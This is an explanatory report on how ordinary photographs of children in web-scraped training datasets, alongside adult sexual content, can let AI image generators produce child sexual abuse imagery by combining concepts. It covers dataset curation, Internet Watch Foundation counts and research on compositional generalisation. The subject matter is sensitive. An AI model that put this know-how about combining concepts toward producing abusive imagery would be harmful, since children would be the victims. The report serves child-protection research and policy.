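# Non-sexual images of children in the training data of AI image generators

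## What the problem is

A text-to-image model is a computer program that produces a picture from a written description. It learns to do this from a training dataset, a very large collection of pictures, most of them with captions. Developers build these datasets mainly by web scraping, the automated copying of pages, pictures or links from the public web. The public web contains many ordinary pictures of children, such as those in birthday party photos, school sports day reports, clinic leaflets and coat advertisements. It also contains a great deal of adult pornography. A model trained on both may be able to combine them into a sexual picture of a child, even if its training dataset contained no pictures of abuse.

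*Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), an early report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child protection organisation Thorn, described how the community around freely available image models had made adult sexual content increasingly realistic. People were already using the same models and techniques to make sexual images of children.

### How an image generator learns

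Many image generators learn by a method called diffusion. For example, a dataset might contain a photograph of a red kite flying over a beach, with the caption "red kite on the beach". Software splits the caption into short pieces of text, called tokens, and turns these into numbers. It then adds random speckle, or noise, to the photograph, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that no trace of the kite is visible. The model receives the noisy picture and the caption, and estimates the noise. The software compares the estimate with the noise it added, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that determine what the model produces) so that the next estimate will be slightly better. It repeats this process with the other pictures in the dataset.

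Let x be the picture, c its caption, ε the noise and t the noise level. The noisy picture is xₜ = aₜx + bₜε, where aₜ shrinks and bₜ grows as t rises. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖² small on average, where ε̂ is the model's estimate of the noise. The caption helps when the noise is heavy, because little of the picture is visible. A model that has connected the word "kite" with certain shapes and colours will then estimate the noise better than one that has not.

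To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and a user's description, then removes the estimated noise bit by bit until an image is left, without looking up stored pictures. Models mostly retain connections between words and visual features, though they sometimes reproduce a training picture closely. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes these features as shapes, colours, textures and object labels, learned from billions of examples. The Foundation is a British charity whose analysts have legal permission to view child sexual abuse imagery and work to have it taken off the internet.

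Developers train image generators on billions of pictures partly because a few can't establish what a word means. In one photograph of a kite on a beach, "kite" could refer to the red object, the sky or the sand. A model learns the right association only from many pictures, including some of kites without beaches and some of beaches without kites. Many web captions also have little to do with their pictures, so developers need enough examples to outweigh the errors. The dataset must cover rare objects as well as common ones, because users ask for both. LAION-5B, a public dataset of captioned web images, consists of 5.85 billion links. A person looking at one picture every second, without sleeping, would need about 185 years to see them all. Developers therefore rely on software to select images, and any unwanted images it misses stay in the dataset.

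Training pictures that show kites away from beaches help a model learn the two concepts separately. The model can then generate a kite inside a cathedral, even if no training picture showed one there. Researchers call this ability to combine concepts that appeared only separately in training compositional generalisation. Much of the technology's usefulness comes from it, but it also means that a model trained on non-sexual images of children and sexual images of adults may be able to produce sexual images of children.

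### What the terms cover

*Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), guidelines that Thorn wrote with the organisation All Tech Is Human and several AI companies, defines child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as an image or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. The child need not be engaging in sexual activity, as the definition also covers lewd content and content that focuses on the genitals. Nudity alone does not determine whether an image is CSAM, so the breadth of the definition matters when distinguishing a medical photograph from an abusive one. Thorn does not specify an age for "minor" and notes that the definition varies by jurisdiction.

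AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with a generative model. It ranges from entirely generated images to real photographs with some generated elements, so the child depicted may be real.

The law treats AI-generated child sexual abuse images differently depending on the country and the kind of image. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that UK law treats an AI-generated image as a photograph if it is indistinguishable from one. Cartoons and other plainly non-photographic images are also illegal, but under a separate category, "prohibited" images. In the United States, according to the Foundation, prosecutors can use federal CSAM laws against someone who produces an image of a real child but must use obscenity law if the image is wholly generated, and one district court has held that the constitution may protect purely private possession.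 Some European Union member states do not criminalise AI-generated material.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own machine and alter it. A closed-weight model stays with its developer, and the public can use it only through the developer's service. The operator of a service can check requests and refuse some of them, or inspect a picture before handing it over. An open-weight model may have no such operator, in which case safety depends much more on what the model learned in training.

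Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. For instance, a museum might fine-tune a general model on a few hundred photographs of its pottery so that the model draws that style of pot convincingly. The museum would not have to teach the model what a pot is or how light looks on a glazed surface, because the model learned this in its original training.

### Three routes to an abusive image

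A model can come to produce CSAM in three ways, and it helps to give each a name.

One problem is contamination, in which a model learns from images of abuse in its training dataset. Investigators have found such images in web-scraped collections.

Another route is combination. The dataset holds harmless pictures of children and, separately, sexual pictures of adults, and the model combines what it learned from each. Thorn names this route, attributes it to the compositional generalisation of "some models", and asks developers to address the risk of having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content in training data for images, video and audio. The Internet Watch Foundation makes the stronger claim that tools that recognise the concepts of a child and of sexual activity can combine them unless effective safeguards are in place. Neither organisation cites an experiment at that point.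 Still, the same mechanism lets a model put the kite in the cathedral, and one would need a reason to think it doesn't work for this pair of concepts.

The remaining route is misuse after release, when someone fine-tunes the model on new material or gives it a photograph of a particular child to alter. The photograph may be ordinary.

This report is about combination, which people easily confuse with the other two routes, partly because the word "training" covers so much. For example, when the Internet Watch Foundation writes that offenders' models often learn from images of real victims, it could mean a developer's original dataset or an offender's later fine-tuning. A reader who assumes the former will conclude that developers could end the problem by removing abuse images from their datasets. But that would address only contamination. The datasets would still contain both non-sexual images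 of children and adult sexual content, so combination would be unaffected. Separating the two would bear on combination, but it would not prevent a stranger from taking a photograph off a school website and feeding it to a model.

The routes can also combine in practice. Fine-tuning builds on what a model has already learned, so an offender who alters a model after release may be relying on what it learned about children's faces and bodies from harmless pictures. The finished image will seldom show how much each route contributed.

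### Who may be harmed

Two groups of children come into this, and an argument about one of them does not automatically carry over to the other.

One group is the children whose pictures went into the dataset. A family posted a holiday photo, or a hospital published a photograph of a rash, and the picture became one of billions of training examples. If the model never produces a recognisable likeness of the child, the complaint is that the picture was used without the agreement of the child or parents and helped make the model capable of producing abusive images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that AI-generated abuse material draws on real children's faces or bodies either directly, in the image itself, or indirectly, through the training data.

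The other group is children who are later depicted in generated images or otherwise affected by them, most of whom may never have had a picture in the dataset. Some are survivors of abuse whose likeness offenders put into new scenes. Others are schoolchildren whose classmates make sexual images of them to bully them, which Thorn also records. Generated images also harm children who appear in none of them. Police identify children in danger by searching enormous amounts of material (reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children contained over 100 million files in 2023), and every convincing image of a child who does not exist adds to the material they have to search. Thorn also cites research that links engagement with such material to contact offending, though the link doesn't establish how far one leads to the other.

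A child can belong to both groups. But even a picture of a wholly fictional child is connected to the children in the training data, and it can harm children who have no connection to it.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

The Foundation's hotline provides the most detailed public figures. In 2025 its analysts identified 8,029 criminal images and videos in 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM. That total excludes a further 82 items they assessed as prohibited, meaning non-photographic.

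The 2025 total was 14% higher than in 2024, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, while still images seem to have fallen by about a third. The Foundation counted 15,036 images and videos over the two years, which leaves about 7,000 still images for 2024, compared with 4,586 for 2025. The analysts suspect that offenders switched from stills to video as open video models became available.

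The number of still images then rose again. On 5 October 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* announced that the first half of 2026 had brought more AI-generated images than all of 2025. *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz*, a report by Belgium's German-language broadcaster BRF, puts the number at 6,310, or 40% more than in all of 2025. BRF gives a 2025 figure of 4,512 and does not explain why it is slightly lower than the Foundation's own 4,586. Measured against the Foundation's figure, the increase is 38%.

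| What was counted | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images, AI-generated, realistic and criminal | about 7,000 (by subtraction) | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos, AI-generated, realistic and criminal | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Young people's reports of imagery they believed faked | – | 397 | 420 |

AI-generated material is still a small part of the material the hotline handles. In 2025, it made up 1% of the 449,298 criminal images and, based on figures in the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, a little over 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos.

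These are counts of files that analysts found and assessed under UK law. They are not estimates of how much material exists, and the Foundation says the totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. They are also not counts of children, since one child may appear in many images. Some AI-generated files may have been recorded as photographs. Analysts used to rely on a glossy look to identify AI images, but in 2025 they found that this no longer worked. They know some scenes are synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know that the scene never happened. Most importantly, the counts are not broken down by route, so they cannot be used to determine how many images were produced through combination.

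The last row of the table covers reports to Report Remove, a confidential helpline where under-18s in the UK can report nude or sexual imagery of themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation runs it with the counselling service Childline. The Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts reports in which the young person believed that at least some of the imagery was fake, whether it was made with AI or ordinary editing software and whether or not it met the legal threshold. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the reports from the first half of 2026 included imagery that met the threshold, compared with 221 in all of 2025, but they took the young person's word that imagery was fake. The helpline only began asking about faked imagery in 2025, so part of the increase may come from more people becoming familiar with the question. Because the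 reports come from real children about pictures of themselves, they are chiefly evidence of misuse after release and should not be added to the 6,310.

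## How pictures of children enter web-scraped datasets

Combination needs ordinary pictures of children in the training dataset, and the large public datasets contain many. Software rather than people selected most of them. It looks for captioned pictures of a reasonable size, and photographs of children meet those conditions as easily as other photographs. The evidence comes from public datasets because outsiders can inspect them. Companies often keep their training data secret, as Hong, Hutson and colleagues note in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), so outsiders can only infer that private datasets scraped from the same web contain the same kinds of pictures.

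### From a family blog to a training run

Suppose a mother in 2014 keeps a blog for relatives abroad and posts a photograph of her son holding a pumpkin. One of the boy's aunts is blind, so the mother adds a description for her screen reader: "Boy aged six with his prize pumpkin at the village show". This description, called alternative text or alt-text, is stored in the page's code beside the link to the picture, and most visitors never see it.

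Pictures of children enter web-scraped datasets through crawls of the public web. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has been copying the public web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot about once a month. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the dataset of the same name, puts the recent snapshots at around 3 billion pages each. Crawlers can copy almost anything that isn't behind a login, including a parent's blog that relatives can read without a password. Scientific American's *Your Personal Information Is Probably Being Used to Train Generative AI Models* lists blogs, personal web pages, news outlets and the photo-sharing site Flickr among the usual sources, and notes that private social media profiles are not included. A parent who knows about robots.txt can add this small file to a blog to ask crawlers to keep away, and Common Crawl respects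 such requests. Many websites only began to restrict crawling for AI in 2023.

Software then searches the code of the copied pages for images with alt-text. The team at LAION, the German non-profit organisation behind the dataset, wanted only these images so that every picture would have a caption. At this point the software has the link and the description but has not yet opened the picture. The description includes the words "aged six", but the team programmed the software only to identify the language of the text, not to act on those words.

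LAION then downloaded the images using roughly 300 small rented computers. Together they could process about 3 million links in 15 minutes, too many for anyone to look at the pictures as they came in. The team's software discarded files under 5 kilobytes, images with descriptions under five characters, and files that were oversized, redundant or possibly malicious. A family photograph described in a full sentence would easily exceed both minimums.

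The severest test is whether the words match the picture. For this LAION used CLIP, a model from the company OpenAI that turns a picture into a list of numbers, u, and a text into another list, v. OpenAI trained it so that the two lists point in similar directions when picture and text belong together. The software computes the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value of 1 means that the lists point the same way, and a value near 0 means that they are largely unrelated. LAION removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored below 0.26. About 90% of the original 50 billion pairs failed. The photograph of the boy with the pumpkin probably passes because its description is accurate, but it would probably have failed if the mother had left the camera's file name as the description. The test therefore gives children no protection,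 and if anything it favours pictures that a parent or school has described with care.

LAION tried to filter out illegal images and gave every picture a score between 0 and 1 for sexual content. The pumpkin photograph is legal and should get a low score. LAION kept legal pictures with high scores but tagged them, leaving users of the dataset to decide whether to exclude them. The tags covered about 3% of the pictures, which would be around 175 million across the whole collection. Unless a developer filters by that tag, the training data will contain both ordinary pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults.

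LAION then published a table of links, without the pictures themselves. Each row contains a link, the description, the picture's height and width, the matching score, and the scores for sexual content and watermarks. No column records the age of the people shown or whether anyone agreed to the use.

To get the pictures, a developer runs a script that follows the links and downloads whatever is still there. Most developers take only part of the table. The Stable Diffusion project used the English-language part, a selection of high-resolution pictures, and a selection that software had rated as attractive. A sharp, sunny photograph of a boy and a pumpkin could be in all three. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research, and advised against using it in working products without careful investigation. According to Hong and colleagues, companies still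 used parts of it to train Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen.

If the mother deletes her blog in 2024, a developer who runs the script afterwards won't get the photograph, but anyone who ran it earlier still has a copy. The description remains in the table either way. Hong and colleagues tried to download 12.8 million pictures from CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion links released in 2023, and found that 21.4% of the links no longer worked after about two years. In about a fifth of those failures, the website had refused access, so some owners had evidently changed their minds.

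CommonPool's curators took more precautions than LAION. They discarded pictures that software classified as sexual, and they marked the faces that a detector found so that the download script would blur them. Neither precaution would exclude the picture of the boy with the pumpkin. Users can also switch the blurring off, and Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector missed at least 100 million real faces. The curators found that models trained on the blurred pictures could still classify people's race and gender much better than chance, perhaps from missed faces or from the rest of the picture. Blurring may well protect a child's identity, but it probably does much less to stop a model from learning what children look like, because their height and proportions remain visible.

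### The photographs from Brazil and Australia

In June 2024, the international campaign group Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photographs in LAION-5B of children from at least 10 Brazilian states. Some showed births, birthday cakes, school presentations and teenagers at a high school carnival. In one, a two-year-old girl touches the fingers of her newborn sister. The caption and the file's embedded information included both girls' names and the name and exact location of the hospital.

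A month later, the organisation published similar findings in another report. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* describes 190 photographs of children from every state and territory, including some blowing bubbles at preschool and others dressed up for Book Week. One photograph shows two boys, aged three and four, holding paintbrushes in front of a mural. The caption included their full names, their ages and the name of their Perth preschool, and the researchers could find no information about the boys elsewhere online. Other captions identified children as members of particular First Nations peoples.

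Many of these photographs originally had few viewers. Families had put them on personal blogs and photo-sharing sites, in some cases a decade before LAION-5B existed, and they did not seem to turn up in ordinary web searches. In Australia, schools had uploaded some, and so had photographers hired by families. One picture of two boys pulling faces came from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted", which keeps a video out of YouTube's search results. A crawler can still find such a video if it reaches a link to it some other way. The parents and teachers had relied on hardly anyone looking for the pictures, which works against strangers but doesn't stop software that copies every page it can reach.

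LAION confirmed that the photographs were in the dataset, but they cannot be used to calculate how many such photographs it contains. For the Brazilian investigation, Human Rights Watch found 170 photographs after reviewing less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B, which is fewer than 5,850 pictures. Applying the ratio of 170 to 5,850 to all 5.85 billion pictures would give 170 million photographs of Brazilian children, which is far too high. LAION-5B has at most about 142 million pairs that its software identified as Portuguese, whatever they show, because Portuguese is not among the five most common languages in the dataset's multilingual part, and the fifth, Chinese, accounts for 6.3% of that part's 2.26 billion pairs.

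The calculation fails because it treats the reviewed pictures as a random sample. Human Rights Watch does not explain how it chose them, and a sensible way to find pictures of Brazilian children would be to search for them, which LAION-5B's search tool made easy. A search for Brazilian school events would return a high proportion of Brazilian children even if they were rare in the dataset as a whole. The Australian figure has the same limitation. Human Rights Watch is still surely right to call its count a likely undercount, since a few thousand pictures out of billions are very unlikely to include every Australian child in the dataset.

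Hong and colleagues started from a random sample of one picture in a thousand from CommonPool. They searched the captions for words related to children and found children's passports and birth certificates, and a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and medical condition. Such pictures often came from news articles and blogs. The parents may well have agreed to the article, but almost certainly not to the training of an image generator.

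The same audit suggests that blocking children's websites would not help much. The researchers looked at nearly 13,000 pictures from websites that a web security company had classed as safe for children. Most showed toys and cartoons, and about a third came from a forum for radio-controlled models. Of another 315 pictures, from sites certified under American rules on children's privacy, only 14 showed a child's face. Ordinary photographs of children are mostly on websites made by adults for adults, such as the mother's blog.

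### Children in older datasets

Research datasets contained pictures of children long before image generators existed. ImageNet, which did much to start modern machine vision, contains over 14 million pictures sorted into categories. Its best-known part has 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes, nearly all named after objects or animals. Prabhu and Birhane (2020) audited that part in *Large Datasets* and found infants and children in at least 30 classes.

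Birhane's later *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) lists the classes. "Crib", "cradle", "bassinet" and "bib" had a very high density of infants, but the list also includes "umbrella", "seat belt", "soccer ball", "computer keyboard" and "screwdriver". Children were in these pictures because they sit in cars and play football, not because anyone had set out to collect pictures of them. A developer who deleted every class named after children would have missed these pictures.

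ImageNet's builders, unlike LAION's, paid people to check the labels, but pictures of children still got into the dataset. Each picture had a single label, and the workers were instructed only to check that the picture matched it. A worker confirming that a picture showed a crib had no reason to reject it because it also showed a baby.

Prabhu and Birhane also found photographs of children in Open Images, a later Google dataset, whose builders had taken them from Flickr without consent. They confirmed this for one photograph with the person who had uploaded it. Open Images used pictures with Creative Commons licences, which photographers grant to let others reuse their work. These licences deal with copyright, and the photographer is often not the person in the picture, in this case a child.

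### Medical and scientific pictures

Medical pictures get into the datasets the same way as family ones. A dermatology department might publish a teaching page with a photograph of a toddler's forearm and the alt-text "chickenpox rash on day three in a two-year-old". The page has to be open for students to use it, and the description has to be accurate to teach them. The photograph would probably do better in LAION's matching test than most holiday photographs. Journals label their figures with similar care, and Scientific American lists research repositories and academic institutions among the places scrapers reach.

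Web-scraped datasets can include private medical photographs. In September 2022 an artist known as Lapine uploaded a recent photograph of herself to a website that searches LAION-5B for similar pictures. It returned two photographs of her face that her surgeon had taken in 2013, before and after an operation. She had signed a form that allowed only private use by the doctor. The surgeon died in 2018, and Lapine suspects that the files left his practice afterward. Ars Technica confirmed from her records that the pictures were in the dataset, and found thousands of similar patient photographs during its search (*Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set*, 2022).

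Lapine is an adult, and Ars Technica did not report how many of the other patients were children. But her case is evidence that a surgeon's private files can end up on an open web page, and a paediatrician's could too. Once they are there, the software treats them like any other captioned picture.

Families publish medical pictures too. Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Image Datasets*, searched LAION-400M, an earlier dataset of 400 million pictures, for pregnancy ultrasound scans. They trained a classifier on nearly 4,000 examples and ran it over the whole dataset. After removing duplicates and checking the rest by eye, they were left with 833 pictures. Standard hospital printouts, black and white with the date and hospital name, were a minority, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The largest group, 120 pictures, showed expectant parents, often holding a scan. Another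 67 were baby shower invitations, and 40 were pregnancy announcements.

Software that reads text in pictures found a name, place, date or phone number in 191 of the 833, and all four in 18. These counts are rough. In a check on 200 pictures, the software found only about a third of the names, and some of what it flagged as names were not names.

The study complicates the idea of a "medical image", because the same ultrasound scan can be a clinical record, a stock photograph or part of a party invitation. A rule that covered only pictures from hospital websites would miss most of the scans families had posted. However, an ultrasound scan is not quite a picture of a child, and 833 pictures are a minute part of 400 million.

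### Platforms that train on their users' pictures

A login keeps most crawlers out, but the company that runs the website can still use what is posted there. According to Scientific American, around 2023 Meta said that it had trained its AI partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and X had begun to use its users' posts as well. Companies revise such terms, so the current practice of either may differ. Hiding a page from crawlers does not affect what the platform itself may do with a family's pictures, which depends on the platform's terms and the account's settings.

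Outsiders can't inspect a platform's internal collection, but researchers have built datasets from public posts. One of these, #PraCegoVer, consists of pictures from public Instagram profiles with descriptions in Portuguese. It is named after a Brazilian hashtag for posts that describe their pictures to blind people. In *Neglected Risks*, Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) ran an AI model over 272,245 of the pictures, and it flagged 41,900 (15.4%) as showing children. The true share may differ, because the model made mistakes, such as counting a woman holding two dolls as a child and classifying some teenagers as adults.

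### How common pictures of children are

A proper estimate requires people to examine a random sample. The best available estimate is for CC3M, a Google dataset of about 3.3 million web pictures with unusually clean captions. In *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) downloaded the 2,267,817 pictures that were still online in September 2024. Detection software found at least one person in 951,217 of them (41.9%).

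The researchers drew 10,000 of those at random, and two of them labelled every picture. They counted anyone who looked under 18, and they accepted a picture if a child was more likely than not. They agreed on 1,675 pictures with a child and 8,262 without, and could not settle the remaining 63. Leaving those out, 16.9% of the pictures with people showed a child. The share for the whole dataset is then

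0.419 × 0.169 ≈ 0.071

or about 7%, which for CC3M means roughly 160,000 pictures. With so many labelled pictures, chance alone would move the result by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

The estimate depends more on what counts as a child. The researchers counted drawings, cartoons and statues of children, so the share of photographs of real children must be lower than 7%. But the software will have missed some people, and the estimate leaves out any children among them. Searching the captions would have given a lower figure, since only 5.3% of them contain a common word for a child, such as "baby", "boy" or "kids".

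The datasets behind image generators are larger and less tidy than CC3M. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, a part of LAION-400M, and found a child in 11.9% of those they could agree on. Because LAION-Face contains only pictures in which software had found a face, this figure is better compared with the 16.9% for CC3M's pictures of people than with the 7% for CC3M as a whole. By that comparison, children are somewhat rarer in LAION.

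People in general are rarer there too. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran a person detector over the 375.7 million pictures they could download. After discarding figures too small to make out, they found people in 107.5 million, or about 29%. If between 11.9% and 16.9% of those pictures show a child, children appear in roughly 3% to 5% of LAION-400M. This assumes that children are as common in pictures without a detectable face as in those with one, which nobody has checked.

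If LAION-5B's contents are similar, it would have roughly 200 to 300 million pictures of children at a rate of 3% to 5%, and about 400 million at CC3M's 7%. These are rough extrapolations from much smaller collections and could be far off. But even if the lowest estimate were ten times too high, the dataset would still contain 20 million pictures of children.

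## How a model combines what it learned separately

Models can often combine things that never appeared together in their training data, but they also fail at some combinations that look no harder than the ones they manage. Researchers have tested this ability with coloured shapes, faces and everyday objects, which are harmless and easy to check.

### How words become separate features

Suppose a training dataset contains red kites, blue kites, blue doors and red umbrellas, but no blue umbrellas. A model can learn each word from what the pictures captioned with it have in common, such as a colour for "blue" and a dome with a handle for "umbrella". It can use what it learned from blue doors when it trains on a blue kite. This makes its noise estimates better than those of a model that learns each caption as a whole, so training pushes it towards separate features.

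When a user asks for a blue umbrella, both words affect every step of the noise removal. One steers the picture towards a dome with a handle and the other steers its colour. Let ε̂(A) be the model's noise estimate for description A, ε̂(B) its estimate for description B, and ε̂(∅) its estimate with no description at all. If the two features were completely independent, the estimate for both together would be

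ε̂(A, B) = ε̂(∅) + [ε̂(A) − ε̂(∅)] + [ε̂(B) − ε̂(∅)]

Each bracket is the change that one description makes, and the changes add up. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) studies sums of this kind across separate models. Its running example combines a model for pictures of a dog, one for oil paintings and one for pictures in general, which together should produce oil paintings of the dog.

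An ordinary text-to-image model processes the whole description at once rather than calculating such a sum, and its features are only partly independent. It is still unclear how the model learns to separate them, according to *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

Models can't always combine what they learned separately. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) prompted a version of Stable Diffusion to generate animals in unusual colours. It could recolour lizards and goldfish but not pandas, for which it changed the background or the lighting instead. The researchers suspect that the training data contained no pandas in other colours. If so, the model had learned black and white as part of the concept "panda".

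### The experiment with circles and triangles

Nobody can be sure which combinations a model trained on the web has already seen, so Okawa and colleagues made their own pictures. Each showed a single circle or triangle, either red or blue and either large or small, for a total of eight kinds of picture.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a small diffusion model on 5,000 pictures of four of the eight kinds: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. The training data therefore included both shapes, both colours and both sizes. Three of the four missing kinds differed in one property from something in the training data. The fourth, a small blue triangle, differed in at least two properties from everything in it. The researchers gave the model a short code for the three properties instead of captions, which avoided the ambiguities of ordinary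 language.

After each pass through the data, the researchers generated 50 pictures of each kind they were tracking and used simple classifiers to judge shape, colour and size. By about the fourth pass the model had the rough shapes and sizes, but until about the tenth it was strongly biased towards red, the most common colour in its training data. Around the twentieth pass it began to produce blue in combinations one step away from the training set. Small blue triangles appeared last, and suddenly, around the fortieth pass. The model eventually produced the missing kinds correctly. When they added a fourth property, a white or black background, the combinations again appeared in order of their distance from the training data.

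They then tried a collection of celebrity photographs, using three properties: gender, smiling or not, and black or blonde hair. The order held only in part. Some combinations never reached full accuracy in the limited training time, and the model mastered one unseen combination before some that it had seen. The researchers attributed this to the collection having more women than men.

In another version of the shapes task, the researchers chose training pictures that linked one property to another. The model drew small triangles where it should have drawn small circles, and fine-tuning on further examples did not fix this. So a model can be trained on every property it needs and still combine them wrongly if two of them consistently appeared together in the training data.

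Okawa and colleagues compare their set-up to research on mice and fruit flies and warn against applying the results directly to large models. The experiment shows that a diffusion model can produce a combination that was certainly absent from its training data, but not how readily a commercial generator does so.

### Why the ability appears late and then quickly

To draw a small blue triangle, a model must get the size, colour and shape right in the same image. If it gets the shape right 90% of the time, the size 90% of the time and the colour 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, it succeeds in about 8% of attempts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). The overall success rate can't exceed that of the weakest skill, which in the experiment was colour.

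Okawa and colleagues give a simple formula for how this plays out over time. Suppose a model has a probability p of acquiring a given skill at each step of training, never loses a skill once it has it, and acquires the skills independently. The probability that it has one particular skill after t steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. For a task that needs n skills, the probability is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p set at 5%, the formula gives these values:

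| Steps of training | One skill | Two skills together | Three skills together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 20 | 64% | 41% | 26% |
| 40 | 87% | 76% | 66% |
| 60 | 95% | 91% | 87% |

At step 5, the model is almost a quarter of the way to learning each skill, but it succeeds at the task that combines two of them only one time in twenty. By step 20, its progress on each skill has nearly tripled, while its success rate on the combined task has risen eightfold. A developer who tested only the combination at step 5 might conclude that the model was incapable of it, even though the model was already learning both skills. Testing each skill separately as well would be safer.

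The improvement looks sudden partly because of how Okawa and colleagues scored it. They multiplied the three classifier results, and when they averaged them instead, the same model seemed to improve smoothly. But multiplying is the right choice when a picture counts only if every feature is present, as with abuse images, which must show both a child and sexual content.

### When combination works and when it fails

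Since 2025 several groups have studied what this ability depends on, and one factor is the type of model. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), Farid, Sahay and colleagues repeated the task with shapes and faces on several kinds of generator. A diffusion model whose training images included unsmiling blonde women and smiling black-haired men produced a convincing image of an unsmiling blond man. A model that builds pictures from a fixed stock of discrete pieces produced a badly distorted one. Diffusion models, which predict continuous quantities, were consistently better at new combinations.

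How well a model combines features also depends on the labels in its training data. When Farid and colleagues left out each label one time in ten, the model failed on several unseen combinations, and replacing exact values with coarse words made the results worse. Web captions are both coarse and incomplete, but the researchers suggest that large and varied data can make up for this, because the model can work out unlabelled features by comparing many pictures.

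The variety of combinations in the training data may well be the most important factor. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on coloured shapes and held the total number of pictures fixed while changing how many combinations those pictures covered. Models did better with more combinations, even though each combination then had fewer pictures, while adding pictures of the same combinations brought no consistent gain. In one set of runs, a model that had seen each shape in about two colours got roughly 40% of the unseen pairings right. With four colours per shape it got between 59% and 100% right, and with six or more it got 100%.

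This helps explain the panda example. A model learns to separate a feature from its surroundings when it sees the feature in many different surroundings, and pandas appear on the web in only one colour scheme. Children appear at parties, in clinics, on beaches and in school halls, in every sort of clothing and light. By this reasoning, a model should easily separate "child" from any one setting, though nobody has measured this for that concept.

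Sethi and colleagues also found that their models handled unseen values inside the range they had trained on but rarely went far beyond it. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, every run could draw a circle with a radius of 24 pixels, but none could draw one of 27. Raising the number of training pictures from 10,000 to 80,000 made no real difference. A model's ability to recombine known features therefore doesn't mean it can produce features unlike any in its data.

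Models have more difficulty combining what they learned separately when a picture contains several objects. *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with scenes of a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours, and removed between 10% and 80% of the 100 colour pairs from training. Accuracy on the removed pairs fell as more of them were missing. Models remained most accurate at assigning colours to objects, less accurate at counting, and least accurate at placing objects at given angles to each other. In a more realistic version, a model asked for two everyday objects that had never appeared together in a training picture often drew only one. But a picture of a single person can meet the legal definition of CSAM, so this weakness gives little protection.

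*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) reports that plain diffusion models fundamentally struggle when the wanted combination lies outside the distributions they learned from. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) finds signs that trained diffusion models already encode combinations absent from their training data, and that a suitable procedure can draw them out. It notes that large models have learned so many basic features that much of what seems new is a rearrangement of those features. Both findings may hold, because the negative result covers only models with standard training whose outputs the researchers combined afterwards. Those researchers expect better results from models that work on a compressed version of the picture, as Stable Diffusion does.

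CLIP provides evidence from real web data. LAION used this model to match pictures with captions, and early versions of Stable Diffusion used it to process descriptions. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for combinations of objects that never appeared together in the training data of several CLIP models. They then tested whether the models could find the right picture for captions that mentioned these combinations. The models did about as well as they did with combinations that were in the training data.

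How well the CLIP models did depended on how often each object had appeared on its own. The useful average of two objects' frequencies, f₁ and f₂, was the geometric mean, √(f₁ × f₂). If one object was seen a million times and the other a hundred times, the geometric mean is only 10,000, so the rarer object limits the result. Neither children nor adult sexual content is rare in web data. However, CLIP was choosing among existing pictures rather than making new ones, and the study covered tangible objects, not actions.

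### How many pictures a model needs

Other research examines how often something must appear in the training data before a model can reproduce it. In their shapes task, Okawa and colleagues found that about ten pictures of large blue circles were enough for the model to start learning to change colour, while changing shape required more. They suggest that a developer might not need to remove every picture of an unwanted concept, only enough to leave fewer than the critical number.

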